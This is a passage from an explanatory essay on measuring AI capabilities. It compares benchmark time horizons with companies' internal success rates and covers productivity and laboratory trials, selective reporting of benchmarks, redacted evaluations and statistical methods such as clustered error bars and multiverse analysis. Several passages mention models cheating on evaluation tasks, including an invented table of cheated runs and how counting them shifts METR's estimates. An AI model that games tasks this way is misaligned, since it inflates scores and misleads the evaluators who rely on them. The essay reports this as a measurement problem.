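One reason for the difference between the two thresholds may be that some of the tasks were impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to analyse a file that no longer exists, or to fix a result that turns out to be correct. METR can remove such tasks from a benchmark, but a company's records will include them. If 15% of requests are impossible, a success rate of 46% on all tasks is really 54% on the possible ones. Here is the same calculation with different shares of impossible tasks:

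| Share of tasks that nobody could complete | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October | Benchmark estimate of 6.6 hours as a multiple of October's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 24 |
| 15% | 17 minutes | 34 minutes | 12 |
| 25% | 22 minutes | 58 minutes | 7 |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 4.5 hours | 1.5 |

If a constant 15% of tasks were impossible, the gap would halve. The impossible tasks would also hide growth, because the horizon on the possible tasks would have doubled in seven months instead of rising by a third. A share of 50% is hard to believe for short tasks, because if agents really complete 80% of 12-minute tasks, at most 20% of those can be impossible. The share could be higher for long tasks. OpenAI could measure the share by asking researchers to attempt a random sample of the tasks its agents failed.

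#### What staff choose to delegate

Researchers presumably delegate the work they expect agents to do well. If so, a success rate on delegated tasks overstates how well agents would do across all research, and Naam's ratio understates the true gap. Success also varied with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

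Success rates can also change because people delegate different tasks. Suppose agents always succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If a fifth of the delegated tasks are easy in March and half are easy in October, the success rate rises from 24% to 45% without any change in the agents. OpenAI acknowledges that its task mix changed, so better choices by staff could explain part of its increase from 23% to 46%. Staff who come to trust agents may instead give them harder work, which hides improvement. Running March's agents on October's tasks would separate the effect of changes in the agents from the effect of changes in the tasks.

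A success rate also leaves out how much work people keep for themselves, so a company whose agents succeeded at 90% of delegated tasks could still be delegating very little. Anthropic reports the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, which The Rundown AI notes is not the same as OpenAI's success rate. By Anthropic's account, that share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings.

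#### Whose working time

METR mostly timed skilled people who were new to the project, while OpenAI estimated how long its tasks would take a person. If those estimates are for a researcher who already knows the code, a task OpenAI put at 12 minutes could be much longer on METR's scale. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. A factor of 5 would turn OpenAI's 12 minutes into an hour and bring Naam's ratio below 7, and a factor of 18 would bring it below 2.

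The comparison covered only a few small fixes, and OpenAI hasn't said whose working time it was estimating. It could check its estimates by timing outsiders on some of the delegated tasks. ErnestScribbler also examined errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans, which add to the uncertainty.

Both internal horizons also fall between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks were barely harder for AI. If the same is true of OpenAI's research tasks, which nobody has checked, a 12-minute horizon represents nearly the same ability as a 30-minute one. The benchmark estimate is well outside this range, at 13 times its upper limit.

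### Naam's replies

An addendum to Naam's article discusses three objections: the ECI may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead, and some of the tasks may be impossible.

Besides using the ECI, Naam compared the companies' data with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, and found that the scenario's projected horizons were 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. This shows that the scenario was too optimistic about this kind of work. It is weaker evidence for the claim about benchmarks, because the scenario was a forecast that its creators made using METR's trend.

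The model-matched ratios of 33 and 41 exclude Anthropic's models, so the objection about Anthropic doesn't apply to them. But they also don't measure how well Anthropic's agents do on Anthropic's own research. Naam complains that the company has not published comparable data and calls on it to do so.

Impossible tasks are the most serious of the three objections, because they could plausibly explain half of the gap and most of why growth appears slow. Naam's broader explanation is that benchmark builders favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can mark. That explanation doesn't depend on how much impossible tasks matter, and the lower success rates on METR's messier tasks support it.

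Naam's gap would shrink from 33 to about three if it were halved to account for impossible tasks and then divided by five to account for insiders' times. This estimate is rough, because nobody has measured either adjustment for OpenAI's tasks, and staff choosing suitable work calls for an adjustment in the opposite direction. Naam provides strong evidence that a benchmark horizon is not the length of job that a company can safely hand over to AI, but little evidence that AI is improving slowly, since the same records show fast growth at the 50% threshold.

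### The developers who were slower with AI

A controlled experiment had already found a conflict between benchmarks and real work. In early 2025, AI models were doing well on coding benchmarks, and programmers generally believed that AI saved them time. "Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity" (2025), by METR's Joel Becker and colleagues, tested whether it did.

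The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

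The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. After the study, they still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

The tasks that allowed AI were chosen at random, so the developers couldn't have made AI look slow by saving it for their hardest work. Becker and colleagues looked for causes of the slowdown in screen recordings, interviews and the data. Developers used AI too readily because they overestimated it. They already knew their projects well, so they had less to gain from help. The projects were large and complicated, with unwritten standards that weren't available to the AI. The AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The time they saved writing code went into writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it.

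Unfamiliarity with the tools may also have contributed. A summary from AI Engineer, which runs conferences for programmers, describes an audience discussion of this with Becker. One person recalled data from Meta in which people who adopted AI tools lost time at first but gained it after three or six months. Following the same developers for a year would test this explanation better than a single comparison.

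These results are consistent with the benchmark scores because the benchmarks tested AI working alone and mostly scored it with automatic tests, while the trial measured how long a person with AI took to finish work to the project's standards. The people were also different. In a hypothetical case, prompting an AI and checking its work takes 35 minutes and succeeds 40% of the time, and the developer does the job by hand after a failure.

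| | By hand | Trying AI first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer who knows the project | 60 minutes | 35 + 60% of 60 = 71 minutes | 18% slower |
| Newcomer | 180 minutes | 35 + 60% of 180 = 143 minutes | 21% faster |

The same AI, with the same success rate, can slow down an expert and speed up a newcomer. The trial therefore provided good evidence about experts working on familiar code with early-2025 tools, but little about newcomers.

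The developers' mistaken belief is a reason to be cautious about surveys of AI's usefulness. In OpenAI's November report, the median of 101 respondents would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Today's agents are far better than those of early 2025, so the respondents may well be right that agents are valuable. But the trial showed that people can misjudge even whether AI saves them time, so the 40% is better evidence of how much researchers value agents than of how much work agents do.

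### Why the trial was hard to repeat

The 2025 slowdown result is now out of date. METR (2026) began a new experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. In February 2026 it announced that the data were unreliable, mainly because many more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that some participants withheld tasks because they expected AI to speed them up.

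Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never enter the experiment. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others. Using AI on all ten would save 25% of the developer's time. If the developer keeps four of the five that AI speeds up out of the experiment, the saving on the remaining six is only 8%. Developers who refuse to join probably have the most to gain from AI, so their absence also lowers the measured saving.

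Developers had also begun to run several agents at once. Suppose a task takes 40 minutes by hand, or 60 minutes with an agent that needs little attention. Timed separately, each task takes 50% longer with AI. But a developer who starts three agents together finishes three tasks in an hour, and those tasks would have taken two hours by hand.

METR concluded from the new data that recent models probably do speed developers up, by more than the raw results suggest, but it couldn't give a reliable figure for the speedup.

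A later pilot avoids both kinds of selection because everyone could use AI and nobody chose their own task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

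Because every participant had AI, the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. It also used only one task, in which participants could measure running time whenever they liked, so it can't show whether Fable 5 would help as much on work that is harder to judge.

### Work that needs judgement without quick feedback

In their late-2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new tests for AI systems and to score philosophical arguments. The models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. They could not run a program to check whether their answers were good in either task.

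Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs from the test-design task useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings can both be true if "useful" is a stricter standard than METR's bar. Counting only useful designs would miss the considerable progress that the graded verdicts show.

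Slow feedback may be one reason models do worse at this work than at coding. To isolate its effect, an evaluator could keep the task the same and let some models see an expert's score for each draft. If those models improved much more than the rest, slow feedback would be a large part of the problem.

Feedback may not be enough, though. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents wrote two research papers and expert reviewers rejected both. In these two runs, the agents' own reviews had already raised many of the reviewers' later complaints, but the agents didn't find creative ways to deal with them. They also dropped research directions that the reviewers found impressive, after trying them on poor or artificial data. The agents ended both runs with hours left and more than half of their budget for AI calls unspent, although their instructions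 encouraged them to use it.

We know less about how quickly such judgement is improving. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Experts have to mark each answer, and they may disagree about what makes a test useful or an argument strong.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

The last case has much higher stakes. By 2025, AI models were outscoring specialists on some written tests of biology. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of questions about practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas. The test did not measure whether a beginner using such a model could work like an expert.

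Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory. They randomly divided 153 novices into a group that could use mid-2025 AI models and a group that had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, but the difference was not significant.

These percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other. When nearly everyone fails, a test can hardly show whether one group did better, just as a saturated benchmark can't separate strong models. The results for individual tasks are a little more informative. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI reducing a novice's chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubling it. It is still evidence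 against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within the study period.

The benchmark and the trial differ most in their conditions. In the benchmark, an expert has written a clear question with the relevant details, and the model only has to answer it. In the trial, a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, decide whether to trust the answer and then carry it out by hand. A model could answer every written question correctly and still fail to help someone who doesn't know what to ask.

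Two further comparisons would help to explain the gap. Experts could check whether the models gave good answers to the questions the novices asked. If they did, the novices probably struggled to recognise or carry out good advice. A second trial could give the same models to people with some laboratory training. If these people gained much more than the novices, a benchmark score would be a better guide to what AI adds for trained people than for beginners. Researchers would also need to repeat Hong and colleagues' trial with newer models, because those tested were more than a year old by December 2026.

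## Reporting the choices openly

Naam could compare OpenAI's records with benchmark estimates only because OpenAI had published success rates for tasks of different lengths. If OpenAI had announced only that agents now do much of its research work, nobody outside the company could have tried another threshold or adjusted the results for impossible tasks. A good report lets readers see where the evaluator made a judgement and work out how a different judgement would have changed the result.

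### Why good faith is not enough

Even an evaluator who has run only one analysis has choices to disclose. Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths* that researchers can often truthfully deny running many tests and reporting the best one. But if they looked at the data before choosing their single test, different data would have led them to a different test, and the risk of a false alarm can be almost as high as if they had run many tests and reported the best one.

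Suppose two AI models are equally good, and an evaluator compares them on five kinds of programming task. The largest gap happens to be in debugging. The evaluator remembers that the newer model's developer had worked on debugging, decides this is the comparison that matters, and runs one significance test with a nominal 5% risk of a false alarm. The true risk is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵), because the evaluator would have tested whichever kind of task showed the largest gap, and would probably have found a good reason to choose it.

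Gelman and Loken give the example of a 2011 study in which the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that students could sense where an erotic picture was about to appear on a screen. Bem told critics that the hypothesis about erotic pictures came from earlier research. Gelman and Loken had no reason to doubt this, but they pointed out that many other results would have fitted the theory. If students had done better in the second half of the session, for example, that could have been interpreted as evidence of learning.

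They add that the problem is much smaller when effects are large and measurements are precise. Forking paths are not a concern when a model's score on a large benchmark rises from 5% to 90%, but they are more of a concern for a claim that one leading model is two points better than another, or that a doubling time has fallen from 4.3 months to 3.6.

Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) showed in *Many Analysts, One Data Set* that honest analysts can reach very different results from the same data. They gave 29 teams records covering about 2,000 football players and 3,000 referees, and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. The teams chose their own statistical methods and together used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position. Their estimates ran from an odds ratio of 0.89, meaning slightly lower odds of a red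 card for darker-skinned players, to 2.93, meaning almost three times the odds. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect. Neither the teams' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained much of the variation.

That range makes the teams' disagreement look larger than it was. The median was 1.31, and all but two of the estimates fell between 0.89 and 1.71. The highest estimate's confidence interval was so wide that it was compatible with almost any answer. But someone who read only one team's paper couldn't have known whether its result was typical.

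### Writing down the claim first

The simplest protection is to write down the claim and what would count against it before seeing the results. Salaudeen and colleagues advise stating whether a claim is about a construct or about something directly observable. Before testing a fourth release, the software company in the earlier example might write: "We expect it to repair more faults than the third release, counting only repairs that a maintainer would accept. We will drop the claim if the gain is below 5 points or comes from a single project."

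Plans sometimes have to change, for instance because a task turns out to be broken. The evaluator can then report the result with and without the change.

Evaluators who notice an unexpected pattern can test it on fresh data. In *Scientific Utopia: II*, Nosek, Spies and Motyl (2012) describe their study of 1,979 people, in which political moderates judged shades of grey more accurately than people on the far left or right (p = 0.01). Before publishing, they repeated the study with 1,300 people, and the effect disappeared. This check is usually easier in AI, because a model can attempt new tasks whenever the evaluator likes. An evaluator with 200 tasks could search for patterns in half of them and test those patterns on the other half.

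A publicly announced goal also works as an advance claim if it says what would count as missing it. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* recounts. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, "according to our measurements", it had reached the goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the same company had set and defined the goal, taken the measurements and judged the result.

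The definition also doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much direction it may receive, and having someone else do the grading wouldn't have fixed that. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. One reader could conclude that the agents weren't yet working as interns, while another could see the interventions as part of working "under human direction".

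Much of OpenAI's other evidence is about how heavily its researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher by usage was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. eWeek notes that this shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI published an account of its methods and called its measurements preliminary. It also has time to do better with its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For example, it could announce now that the system must succeed on half of a random sample of month-long projects, with at most one intervention in each, and that outside researchers will judge the results.

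### Publishing the result of every task

Readers can't recover individual results from a percentage. If they have the outcome of every run, they can reweight the tasks, leave out any they think are broken, or apply a different threshold. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's results and the robustness check of METR's trend both depended on such data.

Task-level results can also settle whether a difference between two models is likely to be real. In the earlier example, the company's second release repaired 30 of 40 faults and the third repaired 35. Many different sets of results could lie behind those totals, including these two:

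| | Both releases repaired it | Only the second did | Only the third did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 30 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Case B | 25 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The gap is 12.5 points in both cases, but its standard error is about 5 points in case A and 9 in case B. Case A is therefore much better evidence that the third release would also do better on other faults. In case B, the third release failed to repair five faults that the second had repaired, which would matter to any customer who relied on those repairs.

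A useful data file has one row for each run, listing the exact model version, the task and task family, the test conditions, the human completion time, the outcome and whether reviewers suspected cheating. The file does not need to include the tasks.

### Error bars for related tasks

The usual standard error is calculated as if each task provided independent evidence. But tasks often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage or several faults in one program. A model that fails one task in a group is more likely to fail the others, so ten related tasks provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones.

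Evan Miller of Anthropic, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), recommends a clustered standard error for such tests. It can be written as

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over groups of ( Σ over tasks in the group of (sᵢ − s̄) )² )

where *n* is the number of tasks, *sᵢ* is the score on one task and *s̄* is the average score. To calculate it, the evaluator subtracts the average from each task's score, adds up these differences within each group, squares each group's total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by *n*. If a model does unusually well or badly on a whole group, the differences in that group add up instead of cancelling out, and the standard error grows.

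Suppose the company's 40 faults come from ten projects with four faults each. The second release repairs all four faults in six of the projects, and three, two, one and none in the others. It averages three repairs per project, or 75%, so the projects differ from the average by +1 six times, then 0, −1, −2 and −3. The squares of these differences add up to 20, and √20 divided by 40 gives a standard error of about 11 points, compared with about 7 from the ordinary formula. A range of two standard errors either side of 75% therefore runs from 53% to 97%, instead of from 61% to 89%. Even the wider range is probably too narrow, because the clustered formula tends to underestimate the error when there are only a few groups.

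Miller found that clustered standard errors on some popular benchmarks were more than three times as large as ordinary ones. On such a benchmark, a gap between two models that looks decisive with ordinary standard errors could easily be due to chance.

### Eight estimates from the same runs

These error bars allow for luck in which tasks the evaluator picked, but not for the evaluator's decisions about how to analyse them. To show the effect of those decisions, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues proposed the multiverse analysis, in which the researcher runs every defensible version of an analysis and reports all the results (*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, 2016). They tried it on a study that Gelman and Loken had also criticised, which linked women's menstrual cycles to their politics and religious beliefs. The original researchers had made debatable choices about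 which days counted as fertile and which women counted as single, and several of their findings disappeared under other reasonable choices.

A specification curve shows how an estimate varies with the choices made in the analysis. The researcher plots the estimates from lowest to highest and marks under each one the choices that produced it. *Specification Curve Analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) uses one to examine a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Few of the 1,728 versions of the analysis gave a statistically significant result.

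In an invented example, an AI model makes 200 runs, half on tasks that take a person one hour and half on tasks that take 16 hours. Most of the tasks belong to a debugging family and the rest to a small data-analysis family.

| Tasks | Runs | Solved | Cheated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour debugging | 80 | 76 | 0 | 4 |
| One-hour analysis | 20 | 14 | 0 | 6 |
| 16-hour debugging | 80 | 32 | 20 | 28 |
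| 16-hour analysis | 20 | 4 | 0 | 16 |

To estimate the model's time horizon with METR's formula, the evaluator has to make three choices. The first is whether to weight every run equally, which makes debugging count for 80% of the result, or to weight the two families equally. The second is whether to require a success rate of 50% or 80%. The third is whether to count the cheating runs as failures or drop them.

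If every run has equal weight and cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 90% of the time on one-hour tasks and 36% of the time on 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 9 to about 0.56, a factor of 16. Since 16 hours is four doublings of one hour, each doubling of task length halves the odds. The odds are therefore even at nine hours, which is the 50% horizon, and 4 to 1 at two and a quarter hours, which is the 80% horizon. The same method gives the other six estimates:

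| Weighting | Cheating runs | Horizon at 50% | Horizon at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every run | Count as failures | 9.0 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Equal for every run | Drop | 12.7 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Equal for each family | Count as failures | 6.0 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Equal for each family | Drop | 7.8 hours | 1.2 hours |

The required success rate accounts for most of the spread. Lowering it from 80% to 50% multiplies the horizon by four to six. Weighting runs equally instead of task families multiplies it by 1.5 to 2.1, and dropping the cheating runs multiplies it by 1.4 at most. The order could be different with other data. For GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, dropping the cheating runs multiplied METR's estimate by six.

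It would be a mistake to report the result as "between 1.2 and 12.7 hours", or to average the eight numbers. The horizons at 50% and 80% answer different questions, so a reader needs both. The two weightings are competing answers to the same question, as are the two treatments of cheating, so it makes sense to report a range across those. If the evaluator had planned to weight the families equally and count cheating as failure, the result could be written like this:

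"At a 50% success rate, our planned analysis gives the model a time horizon of 6 hours, and other reasonable ways of weighting tasks and handling cheating give up to 13 hours. At 80%, the planned analysis gives 1.2 hours, or 2.3 to 2.6 hours if every run has equal weight."

Each of the eight estimates also has its own sampling error, so the range across them isn't a confidence interval. The evaluator can't treat them as eight independent results either, since they all come from the same 200 runs.

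It helps to report which choice changes an estimate, as well as the range of estimates. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) mentions that METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Readers can use that detail to decide which comparison suits their question, which they can't do with METR's overall range alone.

### Which results companies show

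Even a careful analysis can mislead if its author publishes only the flattering results. Suppose a company tests a new model on 20 benchmarks, and the model is no better than the old one. By luck, its score will rise on about ten of them. The company can then publish only eight of those gains and report eight improvements out of eight, and every number will be accurate.

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines which benchmarks 11 leading developers highlighted when they announced new models in 2025. Across 139 releases, the developers highlighted 231 different benchmarks. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% in only one release. Even the most popular, the mathematics exam AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements, so readers often had few shared results for comparing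 two models.

Developers also changed their descriptions of what a benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench's creators present it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it did so. Others listed it under "reasoning", and Elon Musk's company xAI moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence". Criticism of a benchmark didn't seem to stop developers from using it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions came after FutureHouse's review.

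Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks work more as "flexible narrative devices" than as standard measurements. Their data support the claim that the benchmarks aren't standard measurements better than the claim that they are narrative devices. They couldn't see the results that companies chose not to highlight, and a developer may have an innocent reason for highlighting an unusual benchmark, such as having built the model for an unusual purpose. They also looked only at announcements, not at the longer technical documents that often accompany them. Researchers would need a list of every benchmark a company ran to measure how selectively it highlights results. A company could publish that list even if it wanted to promote only eight of the benchmarks.

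Selection can also happen before a score is published. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a popular site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site let some companies test many private versions of a model and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

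Testing many versions of a model can raise the best score by chance. With 27 equally good versions and a standard error of 10 points on each score, the highest score would average about 20 points above the true value. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, the scores differed by 17 points. They also argued that large companies received far more of the site's data on what users ask and prefer, which the companies could use to tune their models to the site's voters.

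The site's operators replied that they had publicly announced private testing and that any developer could take part. They said that a company that submits more versions isn't treating its rivals unfairly, and that testing helps developers find the version people like best. They also objected that the paper's largest estimate of the benefit from the site's data, a relative gain of 112%, came from a different benchmark that an AI model grades.

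The reply is reasonable about the value of testing, but it doesn't address the complaint about reporting. Even if every company may test private versions, the practice can still inflate scores, especially for companies that can afford to test many. New votes after release would gradually remove the effect of luck, but not the effect of tuning a model to please voters. Publishing the number of private versions next to each score would let readers account for some of the inflation without stopping anyone from testing.

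### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Independent evaluators, unlike companies reporting on themselves, may want to publish evidence that belongs to someone else. The terms of publication vary even for a single evaluator. METR (2026) explains in a note on its independence that, for its September 2026 summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, it wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. For a review published in October, Anthropic could have removed any passage or blocked publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

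When METR assessed whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. In return, METR had the right to disclose the removals and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR disclosed that its most informative evidence was mostly missing, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that they are relying on METR's judgement, and roughly what that judgement is about. Redactions can matter much less. After METR's report on GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed three kinds of material that had been cut, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of the cuts affected the conclusions.

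An August 2026 report by Anthropic shows what readers can miss when they see only the public version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public sentence may have been correct, but readers couldn't tell from it whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

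A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the complete METR assessment. On 4 December 2026 the company's head for the UK and Ireland refused. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day that these were reasons against publishing the material, not against sharing it with a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

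Byrne's distinction is a good one, since a company can keep evidence confidential and still show it to more than one reader. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. If the evidence can't be public, a company could give it to a second team, which would make its own estimate before seeing METR's. Similar estimates would be reassuring, and very different ones would show how much depends on interpretation, as the football study did. If the company agreed that it revealed nothing confidential, an evaluator could also say how each withheld item affected the conclusion, for example that the estimate would have been lower without it.

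### What openness costs

Publishing a benchmark's questions makes them easier to check but also makes contamination more likely. An evaluator can limit contamination by publishing the outcome of every run but only a few sample questions, then releasing the rest when the benchmark is retired. Until then, outsiders can't check the unreleased questions for faults. FutureHouse could find errors in Humanity's Last Exam because it could read the questions. Letting a few trusted reviewers see the whole test partly solves this problem.

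Caveats also have a drawback, because readers have limited patience and news reports are short. METR published a range for its estimate and limited its claim to well-specified tasks. But the summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits both and says that the company is developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". A longer list of limitations would have done little to prevent this.

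It is better to put the most important caveat next to the number. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day and immediately cautions that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". A multiverse analysis helps an evaluator choose that caveat. In the invented example, the treatment of cheating hardly affects the 80% horizon, so that caveat can go in an appendix, but the caveat about task weighting belongs in the headline.

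A multiverse can mislead if it includes bad analyses. In the example, the evaluator could have added an analysis that counted cheating runs as successes. This would have raised the top of the range at 50% from 13 hours to more than 22, although a time horizon isn't supposed to measure skill at cheating. A company could use such an analysis to make its model look stronger. Someone who disliked a clear result could also add poor analyses until the range was wide enough to call the result uncertain.

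Choosing what goes into the multiverse is therefore another forking path. Evaluators can reduce the danger by listing the options before they see the results and giving a reason for each. They can also invite critics to propose options, as researchers do in adversarial collaborations, where people who disagree design a study together. Silberzahn and colleagues left the choice of analyses to 29 teams, but few evaluators could do the same for every new model.

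## Separating disputes about facts from disputes about interpretation

Two people can accept every number in a report and still disagree about what AI can do. They may expect different things to happen next, or they may expect the same things but describe them differently or attach different importance to them. Another test could help resolve the disagreement if they expect different results, but it would do little if they already expect the same one.

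It is often hard to tell which situation applies, because people use the same word, such as "reason" or "capable", for what they observed, what they think it measures, and what they want done about it. The procedure below therefore starts by removing that word.

### Restating the claim without the contested word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if, roughly, the two sides agree on the relevant facts and disagree only about the language for describing them. In the classic example, from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. People who argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel can settle the matter by distinguishing two meanings of "go round". He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front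 of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left.

Many words are too hard to define, so Chalmers suggests banning the disputed word instead of defining it. The people arguing then look for something they still disagree about. Without the word "murderer", two people arguing about a defendant can still disagree about who used the knife, while two people arguing about Pluto without the word "planet" may find that they agree on everything else.

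According to spiked's *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (2026), even the most advanced models can't think or reason "as humans do". Restated without the word "reason", this claim might mean that models fail on problems unlike those in their training data, that they solve such problems by a different process from a person's, or that they have no conscious understanding of what they are doing. Only the first version predicts that models will fail at something, so replying with a list of problems that AI has solved addresses only that version.

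Chalmers allows one exception: some words may be so basic that no simpler words can replace them, and people can then have a real disagreement that they can't restate. "Conscious" may be such a word, so if two people disagree about whether a model is conscious and can't put the disagreement in other words, that doesn't show the dispute is empty.

For "AGI is here" (artificial general intelligence), it helps to give each meaning its own label, which Chalmers calls the subscript gambit:

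- AGI₁ is a system that can hold a conversation and solve problems in most subjects.
- AGI₂ is AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work, a definition from Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).
- AGI₃ is AI that can learn, adapt and work independently as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people do, but faster and cheaper. This is close to the definition of "strong AGI" in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

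Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may agree that AGI₁ exists and AGI₃ doesn't. If they also agree about whether AGI₂ exists, they are probably arguing only about which of the three should be called AGI.

An argument about what a word means can still matter. Chalmers points out that what counts as "marriage" or "torture" has serious consequences for people's lives. If a contract gave a company new rights once it had built AGI, the parties would have to settle what the contract meant by "AGI", but they could do that separately from finding out what the AI can do.

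### Comparing predictions for a named test

Next, each person writes down what they expect to see in a particular test, after they have agreed on the model, the conditions and the scoring. Suppose an evaluator writes 100 new logic problems and prepares two versions of each, one in ordinary language and one with meaningless labels in place of the names. Three people predict a model's scores:

| | "Models can reason" | Ordinary language | Meaningless labels |
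|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Agrees | 80% | 75% |
| Ben | Disagrees | 80% | 75% |
| Carla | Disagrees | 80% | 30% |

Ana and Carla disagree about a fact, which the version with meaningless labels can test. Ana and Ben expect the same results, so they disagree about something else. Ben and Carla reject the same sentence for different reasons. As Chalmers notes, whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it as well as on the sentence.

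The version in ordinary language wouldn't distinguish any of the three from the others, so one matching prediction is weak evidence that Ana and Ben agree about the facts. Before they conclude that they do, they should compare predictions for several other tests, such as much longer problems.

They should also check that the test is relevant to the dispute by asking what each person would say after each possible result. If Carla would still deny that models can reason even if one scored 75%, the test leaves out at least part of Carla's objection.

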